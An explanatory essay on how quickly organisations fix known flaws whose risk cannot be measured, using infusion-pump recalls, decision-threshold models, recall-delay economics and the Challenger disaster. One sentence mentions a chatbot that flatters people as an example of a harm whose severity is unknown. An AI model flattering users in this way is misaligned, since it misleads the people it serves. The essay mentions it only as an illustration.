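# How quickly organisations fix known flaws whose risk they cannot measure

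## What it means to know of a flaw without knowing its risk

Organisations that run complicated systems often learn of a failure mode (a particular way in which a system can fail) before anyone can reliably estimate how often it will occur, how much harm it will cause, or how much the system will be used while the flaw is present. This is a known but unquantified flaw. Aircraft, weapons, medical devices, ordinary software and AI systems all have such flaws, and some owners act on them within days while others take years.

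A hypothetical hospital has 400 infusion pumps, bedside machines that feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. Occasionally a pump's screen freezes, and a nurse gets it working again by switching it off and on. Nobody has found the cause, and technicians must take a pump off the ward for two days to repair it. So far, nobody has linked a frozen screen to patient harm. The head of equipment can describe the fault but cannot estimate its risk, and she has to decide whether to pull pumps from wards that are short of them.

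### The parts of risk

Her missing number is really four numbers. Exposure is how much use takes place while the flaw is present: hours of infusion here, flights or conversations elsewhere. The others are how often the pump freezes per hour of use, how likely a freeze is to harm the patient, and how bad the harm is. Multiplied together they give the expected harm:

expected harm = exposure × frequency of the condition × chance that it leads to harm × severity of the harm

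The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, uses factors of this kind in a formula when it decides how soon a fleet needs a fix. Suppose the hospital's 400 pumps each run 12 hours a day, for a total of 144,000 hours in a 30-day month, and freeze once every 10,000 hours. That makes about 14 freezes a month. If one freeze in 1,000 injures a patient, the hospital should expect an injury about every six years, but if one in 20 does, it should expect almost nine a year. Even if the hospital knew every other number exactly, not knowing how often a freeze injures a patient would leave its estimate of injuries uncertain by a factor of fifty.

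Any of the four can be missing. For software it is usually the frequency. Engineers who have watched a thousand metal brackets wear and crack can say when the next one is likely to fail, but software does not wear out. The 2009 technical report presented in *Medical device software*, from the British standards body BSI, therefore advises manufacturers to look for faults that could hurt somebody and, in most cases, to judge them only on the severity of the harm. A US defence standard quoted by the company LDRA gives similar advice. It says that historical data cannot supply the failure probability of a single software function, so assessors should consider how severe the outcome could be and how much control the software has. This approach is sensible, but it ranks a fault that might kill once in a century beside one that might kill next week, and it doesn't help an owner with fifty such faults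 decide which to fix first.

*Infusion Pump Software Correction*, a 2026 notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes two faults in Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump. In one, the interface freezes if a nurse types a rate that has two leading zeros (such as 0010) and exceeds the limits set for the drug, then presses "Back" or "OK". The trigger is clear, but how often it occurs depends on what nurses type, which engineers cannot learn by studying the pump.

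The chance of harm is also hard to estimate. According to the FDA, the extent of the harm depends on how long staff take to find and resolve the problem, on the patient's condition and on how critical the treatment is. Fresenius Kabi had reported two serious injuries and no deaths by 18 November, but nobody can calculate an injury rate without a count of the failures. Near misses, in which the flaw appears but chance or a last defence prevents serious harm, are also hard to interpret. Fifty freezes without an injury may mean that freezes are harmless, or that the nurses on that ward respond quickly.

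A manufacturer may be unable to measure exposure because it doesn't know where all its machines are. Fresenius Kabi, for example, asked hospitals to pass the warning on to any site to which they had transferred pumps. Severity can also be unknown. A developer could count how often its chatbot flatters people without knowing how much damage the flattery does. With security flaws, the risk also depends on whether someone chooses to exploit them. In *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA asks manufacturers to weigh how likely somebody is to exploit a weakness, what that would do to the device, and how badly it could hurt a patient. Past frequency is a poor guide to the likelihood of attack, because attacks can go from none to daily once an attacker learns of the weakness.

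### The dates in a response

Between the first freeze and the last repair, the invented hospital passes six dates.

| Date | What happens | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Somebody meets the flaw | 3 March: a nurse restarts a frozen pump and tells nobody |
| Awareness | The responsible organisation first has evidence of it | 20 March: a written report reaches the equipment department |
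| Decision | Somebody with authority chooses a measure | 2 April: a committee orders a spare pump for every critical patient |
| Interim mitigation | A quick, partial measure is working in the field | 5 April: the spares stand beside the beds |
| Permanent fix released | The maker offers a change that removes the flaw | 10 June: the maker has found the cause and issues new software |
| Fix working in the field | The affected units have the change | 30 September: technicians update the last pump |

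From here on, response time means the time from the awareness date to a mitigation working in the field, which is 16 days in this case. Measuring to the release of the new software would give 82 days, and measuring until the last pump was fixed would give 194. Starting with the nurse's restart adds 17 days to each figure. All of these figures are correct, but an average that mixed them would be meaningless. The awareness date is also open to dispute. A lawyer for an injured patient would argue for 3 March, because the nurse works for the hospital. The maker's response time is measured separately, starting when the hospital contacts it.

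Studies of real flaws differ in this way. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, compares three earlier models of such flaws. One has no date for the vendor's awareness and another has none for the installation of the fix, so only the third covers the whole period from awareness to installation. Customers who buy copies of a vendor's software must hear of a fix and install it themselves. CERT/CC points out that a vendor that runs the software itself, such as the operator of an online chatbot, can put a finished fix straight into service. The last two dates in the table may then fall on the same day.

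Software updates for the Ivenix pumps could be installed well after their release. A hospital first had to update a central server. The maker then sent the new software to each pump, which displayed a prompt before shutting down. Anyone who pressed "Cancel" postponed the update until the next shutdown. The pump could not be used while the update ran.

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) studied 3,758 software flaws that, on the available evidence, attackers had used. They tried to reconstruct when each flaw was reported to the vendor, disclosed to the public and fixed. They could date the disclosure for 98% of the flaws and a fix for 15.7%. For none of them do public records show when the vendor was told, which is when a response time should start. The researchers separate the time from report to fix, a measure of how fast a vendor works once it knows of a flaw,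 from the time from disclosure to fix, a measure of how long the public waits.

Small errors in dates have large effects. In the first run, a data collector recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, and these errors accounted for 40% of the attack dates. Correcting them cut the median gap from 39.5 days to 10.6 in cases where evidence of a fix came after evidence of an attack, although the fixes themselves were no faster. In another case, a 2026 flaw was given the disclosure date of a 2024 advisory because the publisher had later added the flaw to that advisory. The wait for a fix was therefore calculated as 744 days instead of 21.

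An average of repair times also leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, so it can stay the same even as organisations fix a smaller share of flaws. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) gives an example from data on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, while the share of flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26% in a year.

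### Interim measures, permanent fixes and their cost

An interim mitigation, such as a restart, a warning or a restriction, is quick, partial and usually reversible. It requires much less knowledge than a permanent fix, which removes the flaw itself. A guide for engineers that O'Reilly produced with Google recommends emergency measures that work on many kinds of breakdown. Their most important feature is that "You don't need to fully understand your outage to use" them. The most common is a rollback, which returns a deployed system to an earlier version. Others move traffic away from a broken machine, block one troublesome user, or reduce the work the service does. The guide measures success by the time to mitigate, because users suffer until then, whatever the engineers learn in the meantime.

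Some diagnosis is still necessary. If engineers move traffic off a machine because a new release is causing errors, they will see the same errors half an hour later if the next machine receives that release. Preparation matters too, and O'Reilly warns that far too many teams discover during a breakdown that their rollback is unsafe. The spare pump at the bedside is a good measure because it helps whatever the cause of the freezes.

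Whether an interim measure counts as a response is partly a matter of definition. Sistany counts a flaw as fixed only when it is gone from the product, and treats a mitigation as a decision to ship with the flaw present. By that rule, the invented hospital has fixed nothing until the new software arrives. But its patients are safer from 5 April, so that is the date to use when measuring how quickly an organisation reduces danger.

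Even a permanent fix can introduce a new flaw. Version 5.10.2 of the Ivenix software fixed the two faults in the first notice but introduced another, which the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* of 2026 describes. The pump could report a false battery health, typically 69%, then sound an alarm and shut down within five minutes unless somebody plugged it into the mains. The earlier letter had told hospitals to replace batteries at 70% or below, so the false reading also made the battery appear due for replacement. On 30 April, with no injuries on record, Fresenius Kabi told hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in at all times until another update, which it expected in July. The notice calls the risk "remote but serious" but doesn't quantify it.

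Every measure can also disrupt operations through downtime, expense, delay or lost capability. In medicine this disruption can affect patients, as another FDA notice, *Infusion Pump Correction*, shows for ICU Medical's Plum Duo pump. Certain sequences of programming and alarms could leave the pump unresponsive. On 1 July 2025 ICU Medical told hospitals to quarantine every affected pump until it had a patch. Hospitals where this would cause a clinically meaningful shortage could keep using the pumps, provided that staff attended carefully to the message confirming a stop and exchanged any pump that became unresponsive. Nobody had reported an injury. An affected pump was equally dangerous wherever it was used, but whether it was quarantined depended on how many spares were available.

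Sistany lists what a software company must do besides writing a patch: find out what else the change might break, adapt it to older versions still in support, fit it into a release schedule and wait for customers to upgrade. He argues that these tasks outweigh the cost of writing the patch, but says he knows of no published breakdown that would settle the point. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of corrections for AI models already in use, and gives separate attention to emergency shutdown. It lists possible harm to the company and problems of coordination among the difficulties.

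It matters a good deal whether the owner can undo a measure, because a reversible one can be changed when more evidence arrives. A hospital can return a quarantined pump to the ward the next day, but it cannot recover a fleet it has scrapped, and a company cannot take back the published details of a security flaw. If a reversible measure is also cheap, it lowers the break-even probability, which is the chance that the flaw is serious above which acting now has a lower expected loss than waiting. Waiting is also reversible, but only until a patient dies. An easy measure can also reduce the pressure to repair the fault, so the hospital may still be relying on spare pumps three years later.

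### The conditions to test

Which conditions shorten the response, given that nobody has measured the risk? There are seven candidates.

- A cheap interim mitigation. The hospital with spare pumps has less to lose by acting, and can act before it knows the cause.
- A clear cause. Two leading zeros give engineers something to correct and managers something to believe. An unexplained freeze may send everyone off to investigate while the pumps stay in use.
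- A visible incident. One death on a ward may move a committee that fifty quiet restarts did not, even if the restarts held more information about the rate.
- Severity. The worse the possible harm, the stronger the case for acting on a thin estimate. Whether organisations behave accordingly is another matter.
- An outside deadline, such as a regulator's order or a researcher's announced date of publication.
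- The authority of the person who raises the alarm. A nurse can report a pump, and the head of equipment can withdraw it.
- Commercial or wartime pressure. This should lengthen the response, because it raises the cost of taking a system out of use, though pressure from frightened customers could work the other way.

The factors that could prompt an organisation to fix a flaw usually occur together. A death is both severe and visible, brings in the regulator, and leads to the investigation that finds the cause. A prompt response after a death therefore does not show which of these factors led the organisation to act.

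Different kinds of evidence help with different parts of the problem. Decision models can show when early action is worthwhile, given assumed figures for cost and harm, but they describe a consistent decision-maker, and real committees may act differently. Experiments are the best of these methods for isolating the effect of a single condition, but their subjects usually decide about imaginary systems, for small stakes and without a boss. Statistics of recalls and software repairs cover thousands of real decisions and can show which conditions are associated with faster fixes, provided the dates are defined consistently. They rarely show what the organisation knew at the start because, as Sistany observes, outsiders can see an attack on a flawed product but not what its maker knew beforehand. Accident investigators can learn this from memos, meetings and testimony, but they mostly arrive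 after serious harm, so their reports rarely include flaws that were fixed quietly or ignored without consequence.

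## Models of when to act before the risk is measured

An owner who cannot measure a risk can still compare the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Suppose that a flaw is serious with probability p. A serious flaw does harm H every week, a harmless one does none, and an interim mitigation costs C a week and removes the harm completely. A week of waiting then costs pH on average, and a week of acting costs C whether or not the flaw is serious. Acting is cheaper when

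pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H

C/H is the break-even probability.

In this example, a serious flaw causes $100,000 of harm a week (H), mitigation costs $10,000 a week (C), the probability that the flaw is serious is 20% (p), and a study will settle whether it is serious in four weeks. The break-even probability is C/H, or 10%. Waiting for the result costs 4 × 20% × $100,000 = $80,000 in expected harm, while acting costs 4 × $10,000 = $40,000, so the owner should act while the study runs. If mitigation costs $30,000 a week, the break-even probability rises to 30% and acting costs $120,000. Waiting still costs $80,000, so the owner should wait, even though the evidence about the flaw is the same.

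Weather forecasters have long used this rule to decide when a warning is worth heeding. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, point out that the loss can include human suffering, as when a governor decides whether to evacuate a city. They add that someone still has to put a number on it. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers spend an hour running up the hill, they lose $60 of work. A wolf would eat about $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely.

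An owner can apply the rule with much less than a full estimate of the risk. With C = 10 and H = 100, the owner should act whether p is 15% or 90%. H can be uncertain too. If it lies between 50 and 500, the break-even probability lies between 20% and 2%, so an owner who is sure that p is at least 25% should act wherever H falls in that range. When a mitigation takes almost no effort, as with the restart that would have cleared the clock error in a Patriot missile battery, a slight suspicion is enough to justify it. But somebody still has to judge p from engineering knowledge or from similar flaws, and if the plausible range is 5% to 40% and the break-even probability is 10%, the rule doesn't determine whether to act.

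### Relaxing the assumptions

The example assumes that the mitigation works perfectly, has no risks of its own and doesn't affect the study, and that the owner cares only about the average cost. These assumptions are often false.

If the mitigation removes only a fraction e of the harm, acting is cheaper when p > C/(eH). If it removes 80%, the break-even probability rises from 10% to 12.5%. Over the four weeks, acting now costs 56, including 16 of remaining expected harm, while waiting still costs 80.

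A mitigation can also do harm. Nurses may make mistakes with an unfamiliar spare pump, for example. If it adds expected harm K each week, whether or not the flaw is serious, acting is cheaper when

p > (C + K)/(eH)

With K = 5 and e = 80%, the break-even probability is 18.75%. Acting costs 76 over the four weeks, so its advantage over waiting falls from 40 to 4. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar formula for medical treatment, with an added weight for how much a patient minds harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease. An owner who gave double weight to harm from the mitigation would have a break-even probability of 25% here and would wait.

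The arithmetic changes much more if the mitigation prevents the study. A pump in a storeroom never freezes, so nobody learns anything from it. The table uses the original figures (H = 100, C = 10, p = 20%, with a mitigation that works fully) and assumes that the permanent fix is a year away and that a four-week study gives a conclusive answer.

| Plan for 52 weeks | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,040 |
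| Protect everyone all year and learn nothing | 520 |
| Study for four weeks unprotected, then protect only if the flaw is serious | 176 |
| Protect during the study, then continue only if the flaw is serious | 136 |

The owner should protect and study at the same time if possible. Otherwise, studying first costs about a third as much as protecting for a year without studying, even though p is twice the break-even probability. This result depends on how long the owner would otherwise pay for protection. If a permanent fix is less than nine weeks away, immediate protection is cheaper, even though the owner learns nothing from it. A hospital could also give the spares to intensive care and keep recording freezes on the other wards, which would protect the most vulnerable patients and still produce some evidence.

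Averages can mislead when harm is irreversible. In the example, waiting costs 400 if the flaw is serious and nothing if it isn't; 80 is only the average. An owner who could not survive a loss of 400 might reasonably pay 120 to avoid a one-in-five chance of it, as people do when they buy insurance. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates the difference this makes for an example hazard that strikes one day in 30, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. A forecast user who wanted the lowest average loss would do best with false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, while one who wanted to limit the loss in an unusually bad month would accept them on 23%.

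An owner has a reason to delay spending that cannot be reversed. Suppose the owner could replace the pumps outright for 300. That is far cheaper than a year of doing nothing, but it is cheaper still to study the flaw first and replace the pumps only if it proves serious. This costs 140 on average (80 in harm during the study plus a one-in-five chance of paying 300), or 100 if the owner uses spares during the study. This interim mitigation is valuable partly because it lets the owner postpone a purchase that may prove unnecessary.

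### When a study is worth waiting for

Uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, separate two decisions that people often treat as one: what to do now and whether to gather more information. They think the first should depend on expected results, and they argue that informing the second is the only valid reason to describe the uncertainty.

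The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when the owner decides with it rather than without it. With p = 20%, H = 100 and C = 10, an owner who doesn't know whether the flaw is serious does best by acting, for a loss of 10 a week. An owner who knew would act only if the flaw was serious, for an average loss of 2 a week. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 8 for every week in which the owner can still use it. With C = 30 it is worth 14 a week. With C = 0.5 it is worth only 0.4 a week, so a long study to decide whether to act would be a waste.

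Real studies are less conclusive. Suppose a study will either lower the owner's estimate from 20% to 15% or raise it to 40%. With C = 10, both estimates are above the break-even probability, so the owner will act either way and the study has no value for this decision. With C = 30, the higher estimate would change the decision from waiting to acting. That result has a one-in-five chance and would save 10 a week, so the study is worth 2 a week once it is finished. If nobody can name a result that would change the plan, waiting for the study only adds delay. The study may still be worth running for another purpose, such as finding the cause so that engineers can design a permanent fix.

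Doctors face the same choice when a test is itself risky. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is between them. The gap between the thresholds depends on the test's reliability and risks and on the benefits and risks of treatment. If a study of a flawed product would be slow or inconclusive, it makes sense to wait for the result in fewer cases.

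In *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) advise health authorities to compare what they would gain from waiting for evidence with what patients would lose through the delay. They also describe an intermediate option of paying for a new treatment only for patients enrolled in research. This can be the better choice when general adoption would involve large unrecoverable costs, such as buildings or equipment, though patients outside the research may miss the best treatment.

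*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that pauses the development of stronger models. The pause prevents the danger of building them, but the models already in use remain dangerous, so here too delay helps only if safety research reduces that danger. In Gan's main scenario, a company that gave all its computing power to safety research would take 2.9 months to halve the danger. That figure is based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the actual time. Gan therefore asks how slow the research could be before the company could no longer meet both a limit on risk and a limit on delay. An owner with no credible estimate of p could similarly ask which values would make a plan fail and whether anyone can rule them out.

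### What clean trials can exclude

If none of n trials has failed, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is about 3/n. This formula from the statistician Hanley, known as the rule of three, helps in assessing a common argument from owners, that a flaw is harmless because nothing bad has happened yet. If a failure has probability q in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons who have not yet met a particular complication, and applies it when n is above 30.

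After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%. A failure rate of one in 20 would almost certainly have produced a failure by then, so the result is good evidence against it. The evidence against a rate of one in 200 is weak, because 300 trials would still be clean about 22% of the time. At one in 1,000, they would be clean about 74% of the time. Whether this is reassuring depends on how often the service is used. If customers use it a million times a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 100 failures a day, and 300 trials would be clean 97% of the time. Ruling out that rate to the same standard would take about 30,000 clean trials.

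The hypothetical hospital has about 14 freezes a month and does not know whether one in 20 injures a patient or one in 1,000. After 50 freezes without an injury, the upper 95% confidence limit on the injury rate is 6%, so the hospital cannot rule out even the higher rate of 5%. Three hundred freezes without an injury would rule it out, but that would take nearly two years.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody would notice a failure. Software tests often violate the second assumption. If a pump freezes only when somebody types two leading zeros, three hundred tests without that input will not reveal the fault. The limit is also a pessimistic bound rather than a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, and that comparing options with the rule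 can produce incoherent assessments. An owner who multiplied a worst-case frequency by a worst-case chance of injury would overstate the expected harm, perhaps enough to make an unnecessary and expensive fix seem justified.

Evidence about a flaw usually arrives gradually. *Product recall timing optimization using dynamic programming* (Yao and Parlar, 2019) models a manufacturer that does not know its product's defect rate but sees how many units customers return in each period. Under the best policy, the manufacturer decides when to recall the product by comparing the number of returns with a threshold. In a second version, the manufacturer revises its estimate of the defect rate after each period. An owner can use the idea without the mathematics by writing down in advance how many further reports will trigger action.

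### A firm that gains from delay

In the examples so far, the person deciding bears all of the harm, but a manufacturer may bear only part of it. If a manufacturer expects to pay for a fifth of the harm in the first example, its H is 20 and its break-even probability is 50%. At p = 20% it will wait, although acting would cost the manufacturer and its customers less in total.

*Before It's Too Late* (Mao, Dong and Lee, 2022) models a manufacturer that cares only about profit and has noticed a possible defect. The firm chooses how hard to investigate whether the defect is harmful enough to need a recall. More effort costs more money but shortens the investigation. The firm then chooses whether to recall the product at once or delay. Sales follow the Bass diffusion model, in which some people buy because of outside influences such as the media and others because of earlier buyers. Sales of a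 successful product therefore start slowly, rise to a peak and then fall.

A recall frightens off future buyers, so delaying it preserves some sales. But the longer the firm waits, the more faulty units it sells, which it must later repair, and the more injured people it must compensate. A regulator may also penalise the delay. The firm compares the gain from waiting another week with the cost.

Whether a firm gains by delaying a recall depends partly on the ratio of product margin to recall cost. Suppose each week of delay saves a car maker 300 sales that it would have lost to news of the recall, but adds 1,000 cars to the number that will need repair. If the margin is $2,000 a car and the recall costs $200 a car, including compensation, a week's delay gains $600,000 and costs $200,000. If the recall costs $1,000 a car, the delay costs $1 million and the firm should recall immediately. Leaving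 penalties aside, delay pays when the margin per car is more than 1,000/300, or about 3.3, times the recall cost per car.

Mao and colleagues find that a firm will consider delaying a recall when this ratio is relatively high, when the firm notices the defect early, and when publicity about a recall does more damage to sales. Early notice matters because most of the product's sales are still to come. *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle* (Dong, Lee and Mao, 2018), an earlier version of the work, found that among large car recalls, only those made early in a product's cycle significantly affected later sales. A carmaker can therefore have the strongest commercial reason to keep quiet when a recall would involve the fewest cars.

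A firm that intends to delay also investigates less. It gains little from confirming a serious defect sooner, because it would not recall the product sooner. Its main reason to investigate is the chance of finding that the defect is minor. When a recall becomes more likely, that chance shrinks and the firm puts in even less effort. If it is certain that the defect is serious, it makes no effort to speed up the investigation.

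Penalties can make this problem worse. If the fine grows with the time between confirming a defect and recalling the product, a larger fine makes the firm recall sooner after confirmation. But the firm can avoid some of the fine by prolonging the investigation, so that the official delay starts later. The model suggests that a regulator should also penalise drawn-out investigations, or impose a large lump-sum fine for concealment. To penalise drawn-out investigations, the regulator must work out how long an honest one would have taken, and this approach can fail if the penalties for investigation time and recall delay are badly matched. A fine for concealment requires evidence of it, and a fine that deters one firm may be too small to deter another with more to gain. Measuring delay from the awareness date would remove the advantage of a slow investigation, provided the regulator could establish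 that date.

The authors tested the model's implications on car industry data and report supporting evidence. This makes the commercial motive plausible, but recall delays can have other causes, including difficulty in finding the fault. The model also assumes that the firm cares about injured customers only through what they cost it.

### The case against acting on weak evidence

An owner who acts when the probability of harm is low will often act unnecessarily. Roulston and Smith note that if the break-even probability is 10%, as many as 90% of warnings could be false under a rational policy. Many precautions that proved unnecessary therefore don't show that anyone made a mistake. Critics would have to show that the precautions cost more than the harm they could be expected to prevent.

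They may be able to show this when serious flaws are rare among the reports an organisation receives. Suppose that one report in 1,000 concerns a serious flaw, and that a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. By Stephenson's formula, acting on a warning sign is better than ignoring every report only if the sign is at least 111 times as common among serious flaws as among harmless ones. If one report in 30 is serious, the sign need be only about 3.2 times as common. A software company with thousands of ambiguous reports is therefore right to demand stronger evidence before each costly response than an airline investigating its only unexplained engine failure of the year. The company may also lack the staff to act on every report that passes the test, and the basic rule does not rank those reports, because it applies to each flaw separately.

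False alarms do further damage if they teach people to ignore warnings, an effect that Roulston and Smith add to the model. Their simplest version assumes that forecast probabilities are spread evenly and that the proportion of people who comply equals the probability at which warnings begin. The best threshold for a very cheap precaution is then about 58% rather than close to zero. The UK's weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings. The result depends heavily on how people respond to false alarms, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood. When severe events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces costs by less than 5%, because few people respond anyway. Alarm fatigue also mainly affects mitigations that people have to carry out, such as following a notice on a pump, which nurses may stop doing. A rollback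 by the operator of a central service works whether or not users pay attention.

A more serious objection is that a fix may introduce new faults. Suppose that a hurried fix has a one-in-ten chance of introducing another flaw as harmful as the first. This adds 10 a week of expected harm, so K = 10, and with C = 10 and H = 100 the break-even probability rises from 10% to 20%. The owner in the original example, who put p at 20%, would now have no reason to prefer the fix to waiting. The Ivenix update, which fixed two faults but introduced a false battery reading, shows that this can happen, but one case cannot show how often it does. The chance that a hurried fix will introduce a flaw may be as hard to estimate as the original risk.

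The objection is weaker against an interim mitigation that the organisation has used before and can withdraw if it causes trouble. This supports protecting the system quickly and then carefully testing a repair, much more than it supports leaving the system in use without protection while engineers perfect the repair.

### From the rule to real decisions

Roulston and Smith distinguish prescriptive models, which specify how people should respond, from descriptive models, which describe how they do respond. The break-even rule is prescriptive. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its original medical version has been little used in practice, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors treat patients. As possible explanations, they suggest that people may not maximise expected benefit, that analysts may have applied the model to the wrong kind of case,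 and that the original version did not explicitly include patients' values.

Inferring an organisation's motives from its delay is difficult for the same reason. If a firm waits six months, it may have calculated that waiting was profitable, its engineers may have spent the time disagreeing about the cause, or a warning may not have reached anyone with the authority to act on it. Outsiders rarely know the values of p, H and C that the organisation had in mind, so they can usually find figures that make any decision look rational. A model becomes testable when it predicts how decisions will change if one condition, such as the price of the mitigation, changes while the evidence of danger stays the same.

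## Experiments on why people and organisations wait

An organisation can leave a flaw in place because the people responsible have come to believe it is harmless, even if they have never calculated that delay is profitable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. Commentators have since applied the phrase outside spaceflight, most recently to AI laboratories. One disaster cannot show how common the process is, but researchers have tested parts of it in experiments whose participants had no stake in a launch.

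### The O-ring record

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that rubber seals called O-rings should have kept closed. Engineers had first found gas erosion on an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They ran tests and thought they understood what had happened, and the next launch went well, but the erosion returned a few launches later. Each time, a second ring held the gas in. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint.

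*System Effects*, by Diane Vaughan, explains why the warnings about the shuttle were easy to discount. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Damage outside the accepted range looked so unusual that nobody expected to see it again. Eventually erosion became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the problem did not threaten the flight. Yet the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are consistent with a chance of losing the next one as high as about 12%, the upper 95% confidence limit.

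The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that the flight was unsafe. Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready, but Thiokol's vice-president for engineering later testified that he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not.

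Better evidence was available, but the engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, where temperature seemed to make little difference. When investigators added the flights without damage, they found heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the rings, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had given way.

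### Whether the managers knew they were gambling

The rival explanation is that managers understood the danger and accepted it to protect the schedule and the budget. Vaughan began with this view. She told Columbia Magazine that, from the official report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette.

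Vaughan changed her mind after reading the documents behind the report. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, she wrote that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'" and that engineers and managers alike believed it was safe to fly because of analysis of the damage and the success of later missions. Her best evidence is that NASA halted flights to repair other faults when the danger was clear, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Managers who simply put the schedule first would have been tempted to fly with that too. No one had hidden the erosion, which was common knowledge at the agency. NASA reviewed every flight at four levels, but the upper levels depended on the project's own engineers for their analysis, so each review tended to confirm the one below. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking,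 and could not run their own tests.

Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) compares Vaughan's book with the memoir of Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's rocket motor project and represented the company at launch reviews. The article puts more stress than Vaughan does on the pressure to keep flying. Vaughan acknowledges this pressure too, writing that NASA had to meet its schedule to secure funding from Congress each year, and so could not spare the time or money to fully analyse ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. The two accounts differ on whether managers believed they were giving up safety. Gradual acceptance explains the years of erosion well, but it is a weaker explanation of why managers overruled an explicit warning on the last evening.

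In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the vehicle on its return. Foam had been coming off for years, and the programme manager told reporters, "We were comfortable with it". After Challenger, the managers responsible had been transferred or had retired early, and NASA had rewritten its procedures. If a few calculating individuals had caused the first accident, replacing them should have done more to prevent the second. But budget cuts and schedule pressure had also returned, so that explanation could account for the second accident as well as Vaughan's could. The board that investigated Columbia agreed with Vaughan, but she worked on its staff, so its report is not an independent test of her theory.

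The accounts call for different remedies. A larger fine may sway a manager who has calculated that delay is worthwhile, as in the recall model of Mao and colleagues, but it will do little to persuade one who sincerely thinks there is nothing to fix. The second manager needs clearer evidence, or a challenge from somebody who did not approve the earlier flights.

### Near misses

If Vaughan is right, people should feel safer after a lucky escape even when they have nothing to gain from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants read about a space mission and rated the performance of its manager, who made the same decisions in every version. The mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one,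 and both well above the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judged its staff this way would give a manager little reason to investigate a near miss.

In further experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on in weather that could damage its wheels. Everybody received figures for the chance of failure. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave half the participants an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, and those participants were more willing to take the risk. The researchers distinguish statistical risk from the risk a person feels, and attribute the bolder choices to a fall in felt risk.

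A near miss adds almost no information when people already have a reliable failure rate, as the rover's operators did. The owner of an unquantified flaw has no such rate, so a harmless event is some evidence of safety, though usually very little. Suppose the head of equipment at the hypothetical hospital thinks the share of freezes that injure a patient is equally likely to be one in 20 or one in 1,000. After one harmless freeze, she should lower the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 49%, so feeling much safer at that point would be an overreaction. After ten harmless freezes, the probability should be about 38%.

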